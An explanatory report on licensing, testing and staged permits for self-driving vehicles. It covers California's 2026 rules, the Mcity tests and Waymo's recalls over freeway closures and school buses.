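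There is better evidence that the restrictions reduce exposure than that they build skill. Practice probably builds skill. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) reports that teenagers who practised with a parent or other licensed driver had fewer crashes once they drove alone. But it's hard to separate the effect of practice from the effects of growing older or of having a family that finds time for it.

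### Why daytime miles do not give a car night vision

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked whether a machine could benefit from graduated licensing as a person does. Graduated licensing assumes that driving in easy conditions prepares someone for difficult ones, and they considered whether this holds for machines under three common restrictions.

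Novice drivers may not use a phone because controlling the car takes all their attention until practice makes it more automatic. A machine doesn't have this problem, even in its first mile. Novices also drive by day before they drive alone at night. A machine needs everything at night that it needs by day, plus sensors that work in poor light, and driving by day doesn't provide those sensors. Similarly, driving in sunshine doesn't improve a car's ability to detect objects through snow.

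Sivak and Schoettle concluded that a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or lacks them. If it lacks them, experience in situations that need different hardware or software will not help, so the usual reason for graduated licensing doesn't apply.

They nevertheless supported restricted licences for machines in one case, where a manufacturer is confident about everything except, say, night driving and snow. Its cars could take a test for the other conditions and receive a provisional licence that excluded those two. Once the company had better sensors or software, the updated cars could take an unrestricted test and get a full licence. Teenagers also move from a restricted licence to a full one, but the car does so because engineers have changed it, and the miles it drove on the provisional licence may have contributed nothing.

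### Cars that learn from a fleet

The argument is strongest for hardware. If a car's camera cannot pick out a pedestrian on an unlit road, no amount of daytime driving will change that. The argument is weaker for software, because engineers can train it on recordings from a whole fleet, and what it learns in one setting may be useful in another. For example, software trained on daytime recordings of thousands of cyclists pulling out from behind parked vans may also get better at predicting cyclists at night, provided the sensors can detect them, because cyclists move in much the same way after dark.

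Sivak and Schoettle allow for this, since they rule out a benefit only where the situations need different hardware or software. They add, in a single sentence, that their argument is consistent with using machine learning. But it is often unclear in advance whether two situations need the same software. A cyclist at night may be a familiar problem for the software that predicts movement but a new one for the software that identifies objects.

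A machine can handle one situation and fail in another that a person would consider almost identical. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation. It passed all 50 cases in which a pedestrian used a crosswalk, but failed 26 of the 33 in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Liu and colleagues did not test whether training on one kind of crossing would help with the other, so the results don't refute the idea that a fleet's experience in one situation can help in another. The results do show why a company that claims such a benefit should have to measure it.

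A novice driver improves as she drives, whereas an automated car usually improves when engineers retrain its software and install the new version. Until then, the car may be no better after a thousand trips than it was on the first. Graduated licences depend partly on time. Queensland requires at least a year as a learner and another at P1, which makes sense if most people improve over those years. Making a company wait a year with unchanged software would not improve its cars.

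### Learning about a machine that does not learn

"The car needs more experience" can mean that driving will improve the car, or that the people who decide where it may go need to see it drive more. They may need to see this even if driving does not improve the car.

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a car fails on one night trip in 100 or on one in 10,000. The car then completes 300 night trips without failing, with a trained driver ready to take over. Nobody has changed the software, so the car is as good as it was at the start, but the regulator should now be 95% confident that it fails on only one night trip in 10,000. If she then lets it carry passengers at night, it is because she knows more about the car.

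Daytime driving can also inform a decision about the night, but failures by day are much stronger evidence than successes. A car that misjudges gaps in traffic by day will probably misjudge them at night, because it needs that skill in both conditions. If it judges them well, the regulator still does not know whether it can see in the dark. Starting in easy conditions is therefore sensible even for a machine that never learns, because it exposes some bad machines where their mistakes do less harm.

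Time spent under a restricted licence is therefore not enough to justify a wider one, because a car that drives only by day produces no record of night driving.

Retraining the software, like any other update, makes the car's earlier miles less informative about how it drives now. A person also changes with experience, but she usually improves gradually, so her past driving remains a fair guide. A regulator who hears that a fleet has learned a lot from its first million miles should ask how many of those miles the current version drove.

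### Driving tests for machines

Sivak and Schoettle rejected the learning rationale for graduated licences but thought there was a good case for a licensing test. Manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in ability, as people do. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, has since called for a national test that such vehicles must pass before they use public roads. Krisher (2024) reports in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans* that the test would check whether a car can turn left across traffic without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign and give way to a small pedestrian. Liu said the United States relies on companies' own assurances, whereas third parties already carry out basic tests in Europe and China.

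His centre, Mcity, has a mock town with traffic lights and roundabouts. Liu and colleagues describe a two-part programme there. One part, the Driver Licensing Test, puts a car through set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. To set the difficulty, the researchers studied 11,701 real cut-ins and measured how sharply people braked. They then varied the gap and the difference in speed, and graded each case by the braking it required. In a high-risk case, the car has to brake harder than 99% of the people did. The test leaves out trivial cases and those that demand more than any recorded driver managed.

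The car faces each case three times and fails the case if it collides once. If it fails one case, it fails the situation, and it must pass every situation to pass the test. Liu and colleagues used 14 situations, which together represent 71.5% of crashes in the kind of city driving they studied.

The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car through repeated laps in simulated traffic, with other road users behaving differently each time. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 recorded for real drivers in Michigan. Because dangerous events are rare at that rate, the software makes them more common and then adjusts the crash count to compensate. Suppose a reckless cut-in would naturally happen on one lap in 10,000. If the software produces it on one lap in ten, it counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The test can therefore cover many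 more dangerous events in a given time and still estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

Autoware passed six of the 14 situations in the licensing test. In simulated traffic it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Official records of human crashes probably leave out some minor bumps that the simulator counts, but that could not account for a difference this large.

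The simulated traffic also exposed a fault that a list of set situations would probably have missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it in the next version. The car did not learn from its laps, so the improvement depended on people noticing the fault and correcting it.

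On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning across its path and five with a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues intended these tests to show that the method works with a commercial car, and ten passes are far too few to show that the car is safe.

### What a short test takes for granted

A driving test for people can be short because the examiner can assume that applicants have many abilities it doesn't cover. Sivak and Schoettle point out that no American state tests whether an applicant can recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line, presumably because everyone can. Someone who parks neatly and gives way at junctions will almost certainly stop at the edge of a flood. A machine could pass the same test and still drive into one. It therefore has to demonstrate abilities that nobody would think of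 testing in a person, and it is hard to list them all.

The Mcity licensing test is much more thorough than a teenager's driving test, but passing it still wouldn't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. It has 723 cases across 14 situations. Suppose a car passed them all, and they were a random sample of the dangerous moments it will meet on the road. By the rule of three, it could still fail at as many as one in 240 such moments. If it met one every 1,000 miles, it could crash about four times per million miles, which is more often than Michigan's human drivers do.

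The cases are not a random sample either. Liu and colleagues chose situations that represent common types of crash, mostly between people, and tested in daytime, without rain or snow, on streets with a 30 mph limit. None of the 14 situations involves roadworks, so a car that drives past cones into a closed freeway lane could pass them all. The researchers say that testers can add more situations, but testers can add only those that somebody has thought of, which is a reason to use varied simulated traffic as well. Varied traffic also makes it harder for a company to train its software to pass the test without making it a better driver.

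The examiner also has to decide what counts as good driving. Sivak and Schoettle note that people often break minor traffic rules, and that a car that joins a fast freeway at exactly the speed limit may endanger others. They ask whether a machine should pass by obeying the law or by disobeying it. An examiner can leave this to common sense when the applicant is a person, but engineers need an answer before they write the software.

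Liu replies to such doubts that a test can keep a poorly performing vehicle off the road, even though no test could prevent all crashes. Autoware's results support this. It failed 31% of its cases, so ten cases picked at random would expose software that bad more than 97% of the time. A test is much worse at telling a good driver from an excellent one, because a car that failed only one case in 1,000 would have nearly an even chance of passing all 723.

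Some commercial vehicles might well fail a licensing test. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire write that Mcity has run several commercial systems through its own test and found faults that required software changes. They don't name the systems or describe the faults, and as the test's developers they have an interest in its adoption. They also propose that manufacturers certify their own results, which would weaken the test because the companies with the worst cars would gain the most from interpreting the rules generously.

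Passing a driving test doesn't make a person a safe driver. According to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, a novice's crash risk typically peaks in the first two or three months after getting a licence and takes 18 months to two years to fall to adult levels. States therefore give young drivers who pass the test a restricted licence first. A test for machines makes most sense as the entry requirement for a similar restricted stage, where the cars can begin to build a record on real roads. Testing machines has the added advantage that a regulator can make them retake the whole test after every software update.

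## How are driverless vehicles admitted to the road in stages?

California admits driverless vehicles in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which can include a paid service. A company must drive a minimum distance before each of the last two steps, but that distance is only long enough to expose frequent faults. The state therefore bases its decision mainly on the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators elsewhere may accept a company's own assurance, limit the size of its fleet, or approve the vehicle separately from the roads it will use.

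### California's three permits

The California DMV adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. Its *Order to Adopt* for testing requires a company to try its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble each intended design domain before testing them on public roads. On the road, a test driver must sit at the wheel, watch both the traffic and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The driver's training must include recovering from hazardous situations, and nobody convicted of drunk driving in the past ten years may do the job. These requirements go well beyond the briefing that participants on the Volvo test track received. Members of the public may ride along during testing, but the company may not charge them.

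The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment sets out what a company must do before it can offer a service. The table combines the minimum distances from both sets of rules.

| What the company wants to do | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a safety driver | No minimum | No minimum |
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
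| Deploy without a driver | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Another 500,000 miles without a driver |
| Make one of seven changes to its permit | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Until April, California excluded heavy vehicles, which are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more and are mostly trucks. Their makers must drive 500,000 miles at each step, but up to 400,000 of those can be in other states. Vehicles that cannot go faster than 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles at each step. A Level 3 car, which must always have someone in the driver's seat, needs 50,000 miles with a safety driver and skips the driverless stage.

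A company applying to deploy a driverless car submits its crash reports from the past year and records of hard braking and of cars that got stuck in traffic. The rules set no pass mark for any of these. The DMV must approve a complete application if the testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the rules never define this phrase. A testing permit lasts two years, while a deployment permit does not expire.

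### Widening and narrowing a permit

A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it does any of seven things: change the level of automation, use a new type of road, operate in a new area, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, remove a restriction such as one on bad weather, add a make or model, or change the days or hours of operation. Each application needs an updated safety case as well as the extra miles.

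The list puts into law much of the case for judging a machine separately in each condition, since a good record on city streets does not entitle a company to use freeways. But the extra miles are weaker evidence than they could be, because the mileage rule lets a company that already carries passengers without a driver in town drive all 25,000 miles on the new type of road with a safety driver on board.

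The list omits new software, although an update can change how a car behaves everywhere. Requiring 25,000 miles for every release would delay repairs, so the DMV could instead ask for evidence that the new version does no worse than the old one when engineers run both through the same recorded scenes.

A company also does not have to amend its permit to add more cars of an approved model. It can go from 100 cars to 1,000, although any undiscovered fault would then do harm ten times as often.

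The speed rule leaves a smaller gap. An increase from 50 to 65 miles an hour does not trigger the rule because it is exactly 15, but it raises a car's energy in a crash by 69%. A company that wanted the higher speed would often also want to use a new type of road, and would have to apply for that reason.

California's DMV can also narrow a permit without cancelling it. Its deployment rules let it reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the design domain by place, road type or weather, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle. The DMV's press release announcing the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also includes speed limits among these powers. The regulation's list does not mention speed, but it is open-ended.

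The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning that someone is likely to be severely injured if the service continues while the DMV investigates. It used this power in its freeway order against Waymo. Such powers make it less dangerous to admit a vehicle on incomplete evidence, provided that the DMV hears about problems before they hurt people.

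### What can 50,000 miles show?

By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles, so they would have about a 1% chance of one in 50,000 miles. A fleet with ten times the human rate would still have a 90% chance of finishing its 50,000 driverless test miles without a serious crash, and a fleet with 100 times the rate would have a 34% chance. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash rules out only rates above about 280 times the human rate.

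According to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, and it does so despite research showing that proving safety can take hundreds of millions of miles. The 50,000-mile minimum is too short to prove that a system rarely has serious crashes, but it can still keep out bad systems. A fault that occurs every 5,000 miles would appear about ten times in 50,000. At the rate it crashed in Mcity's simulated traffic, Autoware would crash about 150 times over that distance. The test need not take long, since ten cars that each drive 6,000 miles a month can finish it in less than a month.

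Testing is much more likely to miss faults in uncommon conditions. Suppose a car meets one lane closure every 1,000 miles and drives into the closed lane one time in 100. It will meet about 50 closures in its driverless test miles, and it has a 60% chance of handling them all correctly. If the company's fleet later drives 16 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, its cars will enter about 160 closed lanes a month.

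The rules require companies to test "throughout" the design domain but set no minimum mileage for each part of it. If 1% of the miles are near freeway roadworks, a company applying for its first deployment permit will have driven only 500 miles there without a driver. One adding freeways to an existing permit may have driven 250, with someone at the wheel.

Crashes reveal even less in the first stage, because the safety driver should prevent them. The DMV therefore needs to know when and why the driver took over. Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the driver or the car switched off autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report monthly on takeovers in response to a malfunction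 that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report these even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

The change removes a perverse incentive, because companies used to look worse if they told their drivers to be cautious. But "malfunction" could leave out some of the most informative cases. If the software misreads a row of cones while every sensor and computer is working, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition also covers "degraded" driving, and construction is one of the causes a company can give, so the DMV has grounds to insist on a report. It should insist, because the driver's intervention may be the only sign that the car would have entered the coned-off lane.

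### What the safety case has to carry

Because the miles say so little about rare conditions and severe crashes, the safety case has to supply most of the evidence on both. The California DMV's testing rules list 14 areas that it must cover:

- the intended use, the design domain, the system's design and its integration with the vehicle;
- testing, interaction with people in and around the vehicle, and the company's system for managing safety;
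- maintenance, remote operations, response to incidents and response after a crash;
- dealings with police and firefighters, cybersecurity, and misuse by passengers.

Ten of the areas apply from the first stage. The design domain, remote operations, emergency services and misuse apply only once the driver has left the vehicle.

The list covers the staff and equipment that support the car as well as its driving. For example, a company must describe how a car calls for remote help, how quickly someone responds and how long signals take to reach the car. It must also tell the DMV how it sets the number of remote assistants on duty. Waymo's cars might not have waited so long at San Francisco's dark traffic lights in December 2025 if the company's staffing calculation had assumed a citywide power cut.

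For an uncommon hazard such as a freeway lane closure, a good safety case would combine road data with track and simulation tests, and explain what happens if the car fails to detect the cones. That explanation cannot rely on the car stopping when it leaves its design domain, because a car that misses the cones does not detect that it has left. The rules encourage such reasoning by suggesting that companies describe how they test for dangerous situations they have not yet identified, but they do not require a separate argument about roadworks.

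A company will naturally collect evidence in favour of its own vehicle, so someone else has to examine its safety case for gaps. Until now, American companies have mostly described their safety work in voluntary reports to NHTSA. Covington says the agency neither approves these reports nor comments on them. California's DMV will evaluate the safety cases it receives and may call in outside experts.

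The California DMV asks for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and does not require all the evidence, on the grounds that it may be highly technical and voluminous. That is true, but a summary can make a weak simulation sound like a strong one. The DMV can ask for more information, and it would do well to request the underlying data for a few critical claims in each application.

The DMV also declined to prescribe a single engineering standard, saying that none yet covers everything. Companies must say which standards and methods they used. Some objected that this requirement goes beyond the usual definition of a safety case, such as the one in UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. The DMV rejected the objection. Its approach suits a technology that is still changing, but two companies could submit arguments so different that officials would struggle to hold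 both companies to the same level of risk.

### A separate permit to carry passengers

To run a taxi service with automated vehicles in California, a company needs permits from both the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates services that carry passengers for hire. Under a scheme the CPUC completed in 2020, a company can carry passengers free of charge in a pilot and then charge fares under a deployment permit. Both kinds of permit are available with or without a safety driver. The DMV mainly considers whether the vehicle drives safely, while the CPUC also considers the passengers, who may need help when a car stops in an unsafe place or a stranger tries to get in.

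The two agencies can reach their decisions many months apart. The DMV approved a larger area for Waymo in November 2025. In January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve a safety plan for carrying passengers there, but the CPUC suspended the request. On August 14, 2026, Waymo announced that the commission had given its approval. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that the decision should let the company offer rides in 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego for the first time. The outlet relied on Waymo's announcement because the commission had not yet published the outcome.

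Waymo said it would expand gradually across the 18 counties, following its own safety framework. For much of the new area, the company will therefore make the next decision, which is when to begin.

### How other places decide

AAMVA's *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems, Edition 4* offers a common framework for states that want to regulate these vehicles but takes no position on whether they should. States have made very different choices.

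Nevada lets companies self-certify that their vehicles meet state requirements. A paid service also needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which in August 2026 approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to operate in Clark County, the area around Las Vegas. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists limits of 5,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari during the first 12 months. The companies need approval before changing their design domain or service boundaries.

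A fleet cap limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, which California's list of seven changes does not do. But Nevada's caps are high. If each car drove 200 miles a day, 5,000 cars would cover a million miles daily, ten times the distance California requires of a light vehicle across both testing stages. The caps also apply for a fixed period, and the Authority announced no crash rate or mileage that a company must reach before its fleet can grow. Nor did it say why Tesla may run five times as many cars as Waymo, which has by far the larger published driverless record. If the caps were meant to match exposure to evidence, Waymo's would presumably be higher than Tesla's.

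Texas has relied even more on companies' own judgement. From 2017 it let them run driverless vehicles without a special permit. A 2025 law requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which grants it largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails. The state can later suspend or restrict the authorisation. This approach gets useful machines onto the road quickly, and is one reason driverless trucking advanced in Texas while California still excluded heavy vehicles. The drawback is that the first independent check may come after a crash.

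New York has kept companies at the first stage. In August 2025, New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a trained specialist at the wheel because state law required a licensed driver in the vehicle. Supervised testing protects the public while engineers find faults, but companies that never move past it cannot log the rider-only miles that would show how the cars perform alone.

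Germany approves driverless vehicles and their operating areas separately, while American permits often combine the two decisions. Under a 2021 German law, a federal authority approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve each area where it will operate. A company with an approved vehicle must therefore still justify using it on particular roads. The law also requires a person, who may work remotely, to supervise the vehicle and be able to switch it off.

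Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives separate legal duties to the company responsible for how a vehicle drives and to the vehicle's operator. The government must authorise the vehicle and license the operator. It plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 and has introduced permits for earlier passenger pilots. These permits need the consent of local taxi-licensing authorities. The British regulator, like California's, will have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a vehicle meets its "careful and competent" standard.

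In China, national ministries run a pilot programme and cities control much of the road testing. Beijing removed the driver in smaller steps than California did. From 2022, it let companies move the safety worker from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the car. Someone in the passenger seat may still be able to stop the car but can no longer steer around a hazard. This gives the company a more realistic test of its system while keeping some protection. In traffic where stopping is dangerous, that protection is weaker than it might seem.

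### Federal rules in the United States

Federal law leaves most decisions about admitting driverless vehicles to the road to the states. NHTSA sets standards for vehicle equipment, investigates defects and requires crash reports, but companies certify their own compliance. As of spring 2026, no federal agency had to approve an automated driving system before it went on the road. A company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from equipment standards written for human drivers, but the exemption deals with the missing equipment and does not show that the software can drive.

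The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill still pending in Congress when Sidley published its analysis in spring 2026, would stop states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose makers had developed a safety case. Sidley expected the bill to raise complex questions about how much authority states would keep. California officials examine a safety case before they decide whether to admit a vehicle, but the bill could take that decision away from them once a company has one. A single national review would spare companies from repeating the work in 50 states, but only if some federal body examined safety cases as closely as a good state regulator would.

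### The stages companies set for themselves

Most companies move in smaller steps than the law requires. They usually begin in a new city with a safety driver at the wheel. They then remove the driver and carry employees first, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon test without a safety driver in San Diego, Denver, Tampa and Las Vegas.

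Changing who rides in the car has some uses. Employees are more likely to report an odd manoeuvre and to know what to do if the car gets stuck, and invited riders reveal problems with pick-ups before thousands of customers have them. But the driving is equally hard whoever the passenger is, so a road worker or cyclist faces the same risk from the car. Only steps that change the roads, the conditions, the software or the number of cars matter to people outside the car.

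Waymo's move to freeways shows that a company can spend a long time on such a step and still miss something. It began carrying employees on freeways around Phoenix without a driver in January 2024 and opened freeway rides to the public there, in the Bay Area and in Los Angeles in November 2025. Its cars still drove into construction zones in 2026. Waymo has published crash data and papers on how it decides that a release is ready, but it has not published a separate crash rate for freeways, which would be most useful to an outsider judging the move.

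Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat, and began some rides without the employee in January 2026. The safety figures it publishes come mostly from customers using its partial automation, who are supposed to intervene when the system makes a mistake. The figures may show that the driver and the software work well together, but they don't show how often the software would crash without a driver to intervene, which a company needs to know before it removes the person.

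Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks, has described its evidence in more detail. Before it began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, it published a safety report and announced that it had completed the safety case for that route. It also cited about three million miles of supervised driving. That is three times California's total for heavy vehicles, but far too few miles to compare death rates, and someone was in the cab to prevent crashes. The stronger part of Aurora's case was its narrow scope. It started on one route by day and added night driving that July, after further testing.

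The truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, soon asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that its system did not need the person to operate safely. A supplier had in effect imposed a restriction that neither Texas nor Aurora's own safety case required.

### Are the gates worth the wait?

Delay can lead to more deaths and injuries if the machine is safer than the people it would replace. Outside San Francisco, Waymo's cars have had about 1.8 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. The CPUC took seven months to approve the larger area. Suppose Waymo could otherwise have replaced a million miles of human driving each month during that time. If its record carried over to the new counties, the delay led to about 13 additional injury crashes.

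The estimate assumes that Waymo's record carries over, which is part of what a regulator has to check, and that Waymo had no use for the cars elsewhere. Still, delay has a real downside when a company has a strong record on similar roads. The downside is much more doubtful when a company has no driverless record. This is a reason to decide faster on the first kind of company, and to avoid delay that produces no evidence, such as three months in which an application sits in an office.

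Another complaint is that the thresholds are arbitrary. In a letter on a revised draft of the rules, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that minor changes could require another 250,000 test miles for heavy vehicles. Its examples included new hours of operation, a different vehicle model and a few extra local roads.

The group has a point about some of these changes. Extending a daytime service to midnight adds darkness and drunk pedestrians, while extending it from Friday to Saturday morning may add almost nothing new, but the rules require the same distance for both. Read literally, they even cover a company that wants to shorten its hours. A different model could matter a great deal if its sensors sit at another height or the truck takes longer to stop. The DMV could keep its list of changes but base the required distance on how much the new conditions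 differ from the old. The company would have to show that they are similar. Officials would need to use more judgement and would face more disputes, which is presumably why regulators like fixed numbers.

Cruise's collapse suggests that a bad crash can destroy a company, which gives developers some reason to be careful. Some people argue that this is reason enough, but a company short of money may still gamble on an early launch, and the people its cars injure do not share in the profits if the gamble succeeds. Careful competitors can also suffer if the public stops trusting all driverless cars. Clear requirements can help companies plan, too. Kodiak Robotics, another developer of self-driving trucks, said that California's rules provide clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The Teamsters, a union that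 represents truck drivers, opposed the rules and promised to challenge them in court.

A better objection to California's system is that it checks companies at the wrong point. The state examines a company closely when it moves from a test fleet to a service, but then lets it add any number of approved cars. An assessor who began 50% confident that the cars had no dangerous fault, and then saw them complete 50,000 driverless miles without a mishap, could use the method of Bishop and colleagues to justify only about 10,000 more miles. Ten cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take five days to cover that distance, while 5,000 cars would take about 15 minutes.

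A regulator could therefore make the entry test easier and limit how fast the fleet grows. It might admit a few dozen cars after a modest test, let the fleet double after each period with a good enough record, and count miles separately for freeways, night driving and any other condition in which the cars may fail differently. A company with a long record on similar roads elsewhere could start with more cars. Good cars would reach the public sooner than under a single demanding test, and a hidden fault would endanger fewer people before somebody noticed it.

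## When is permission narrowed or withdrawn, and what earns it back?

If a fault endangers people in one condition and the company's fixes have not held, a regulator can reasonably narrow the permit before anyone gets hurt. Withdrawing the whole permit makes sense if the fault affects every condition, or if the regulator can no longer believe what the company tells it. To win permission back, the company needs evidence from the condition in which its system failed, and driving in ordinary conditions provides very little of that evidence.

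### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes how one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make the fleet more aware of closures.

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up past construction signs that month, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and on June 8 it decided to recall the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver.

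According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo's update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. The company also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more. It installed the update between June 16 and June 29 and began resuming freeway driving on June 25. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that passengers returned to the freeways from July 29. In September, Waymo added freeway rides in Austin.

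The entries began again in October. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight between October 1 and November 6, citing the company's later recall filing. They presumably include the November 5 incident in which three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic so a crew could clear debris. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

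On November 6, Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from more freeway closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later.

The California DMV's order of November 11 restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order became public on November 17, when Waymo said it had paused driverless freeway driving in its other markets too. On November 19, the company filed two more recalls, each covering about 4,500 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had not yet found a fix, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand.

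### Corrections that did not hold

Waymo took corrective action three times, in April, in June and on November 6, and after each one its cars entered closed lanes again. In Phoenix the cars ignored signs on ramps, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones from the next lane, so the May entries don't prove that the April measures failed to do what Waymo designed them to do. The autumn entries are harder to excuse this way, because the June update was supposed to help cars recognise freeway works of any kind.

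The federal recall process did not require anyone outside the company to approve that update. The company proposes a remedy, and NHTSA can investigate later if the remedy seems not to work. In a letter, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's notice and asked the company to check that the details were correct. In California, the DMV's spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". The state had evidently been willing to let the cars return because of those actions.

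The November recall counts entries from October 1, nine weeks after passengers returned to the freeways. If there were none in those nine weeks, the DMV had some reason to think the update had worked. Eleven entries in the next 40 days would then suggest something had changed, such as the amount of freeway driving, the software or the kinds of closure the cars met. If there were earlier entries, the update may never have worked well. The DMV needs to know which it was before it can judge a second fix.

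### Buses, floods and hand signals

Waymo's other recalls also concern situations that any driver would recognise.

| Recall | What the cars did | Waymo's first response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | New software | More violations, but no citations after March 2026 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Detected deep water, slowed down and kept going | No driving when and where flooding was likely | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month |
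| Freeway works, June 2026 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | New software and more remote help | 11 more entries from October 1 |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | Stopped for an officer, then moved off after losing sight of him | New software | Too early to tell |

An update caused the school-bus fault. Waymo's software already had a feature that stopped cars from getting in the way of buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Each feature seemed sensible, but together they sometimes made the software treat a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking it. The car then drove on to get out of the way, which was illegal and dangerous.

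Police issued Waymo 12 citations for illegally passing stopped school buses between September 25 and November 14, 2025. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. None of these incidents involved a collision, so a crash rate would not have revealed the fault. Waymo could perhaps have found it before release by running the old and new software through the same recordings of stopped school buses.

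Waymo finished installing a software update on November 17 and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's buses, but its cars kept passing them illegally. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one that week.

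In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened afterwards. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is good evidence of improvement, because Austin had recorded about five violations a month in the autumn and early winter, and at that pace would have recorded about 20 more in April, May, September and October. But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, so NHTSA should also check the district's records and Waymo's logs.

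The flood recall began on April 20, 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its software only slowed the car down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These limits were probably too narrow at first, because Waymo had to pause service in two states the following month.

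Waymo's engineers presumably knew about floods, school buses and road cones before the cars encountered them. Deployment revealed that the software responded badly to certain combinations of known conditions, such as when a bus had stopped and the software classified the car as blocking it.

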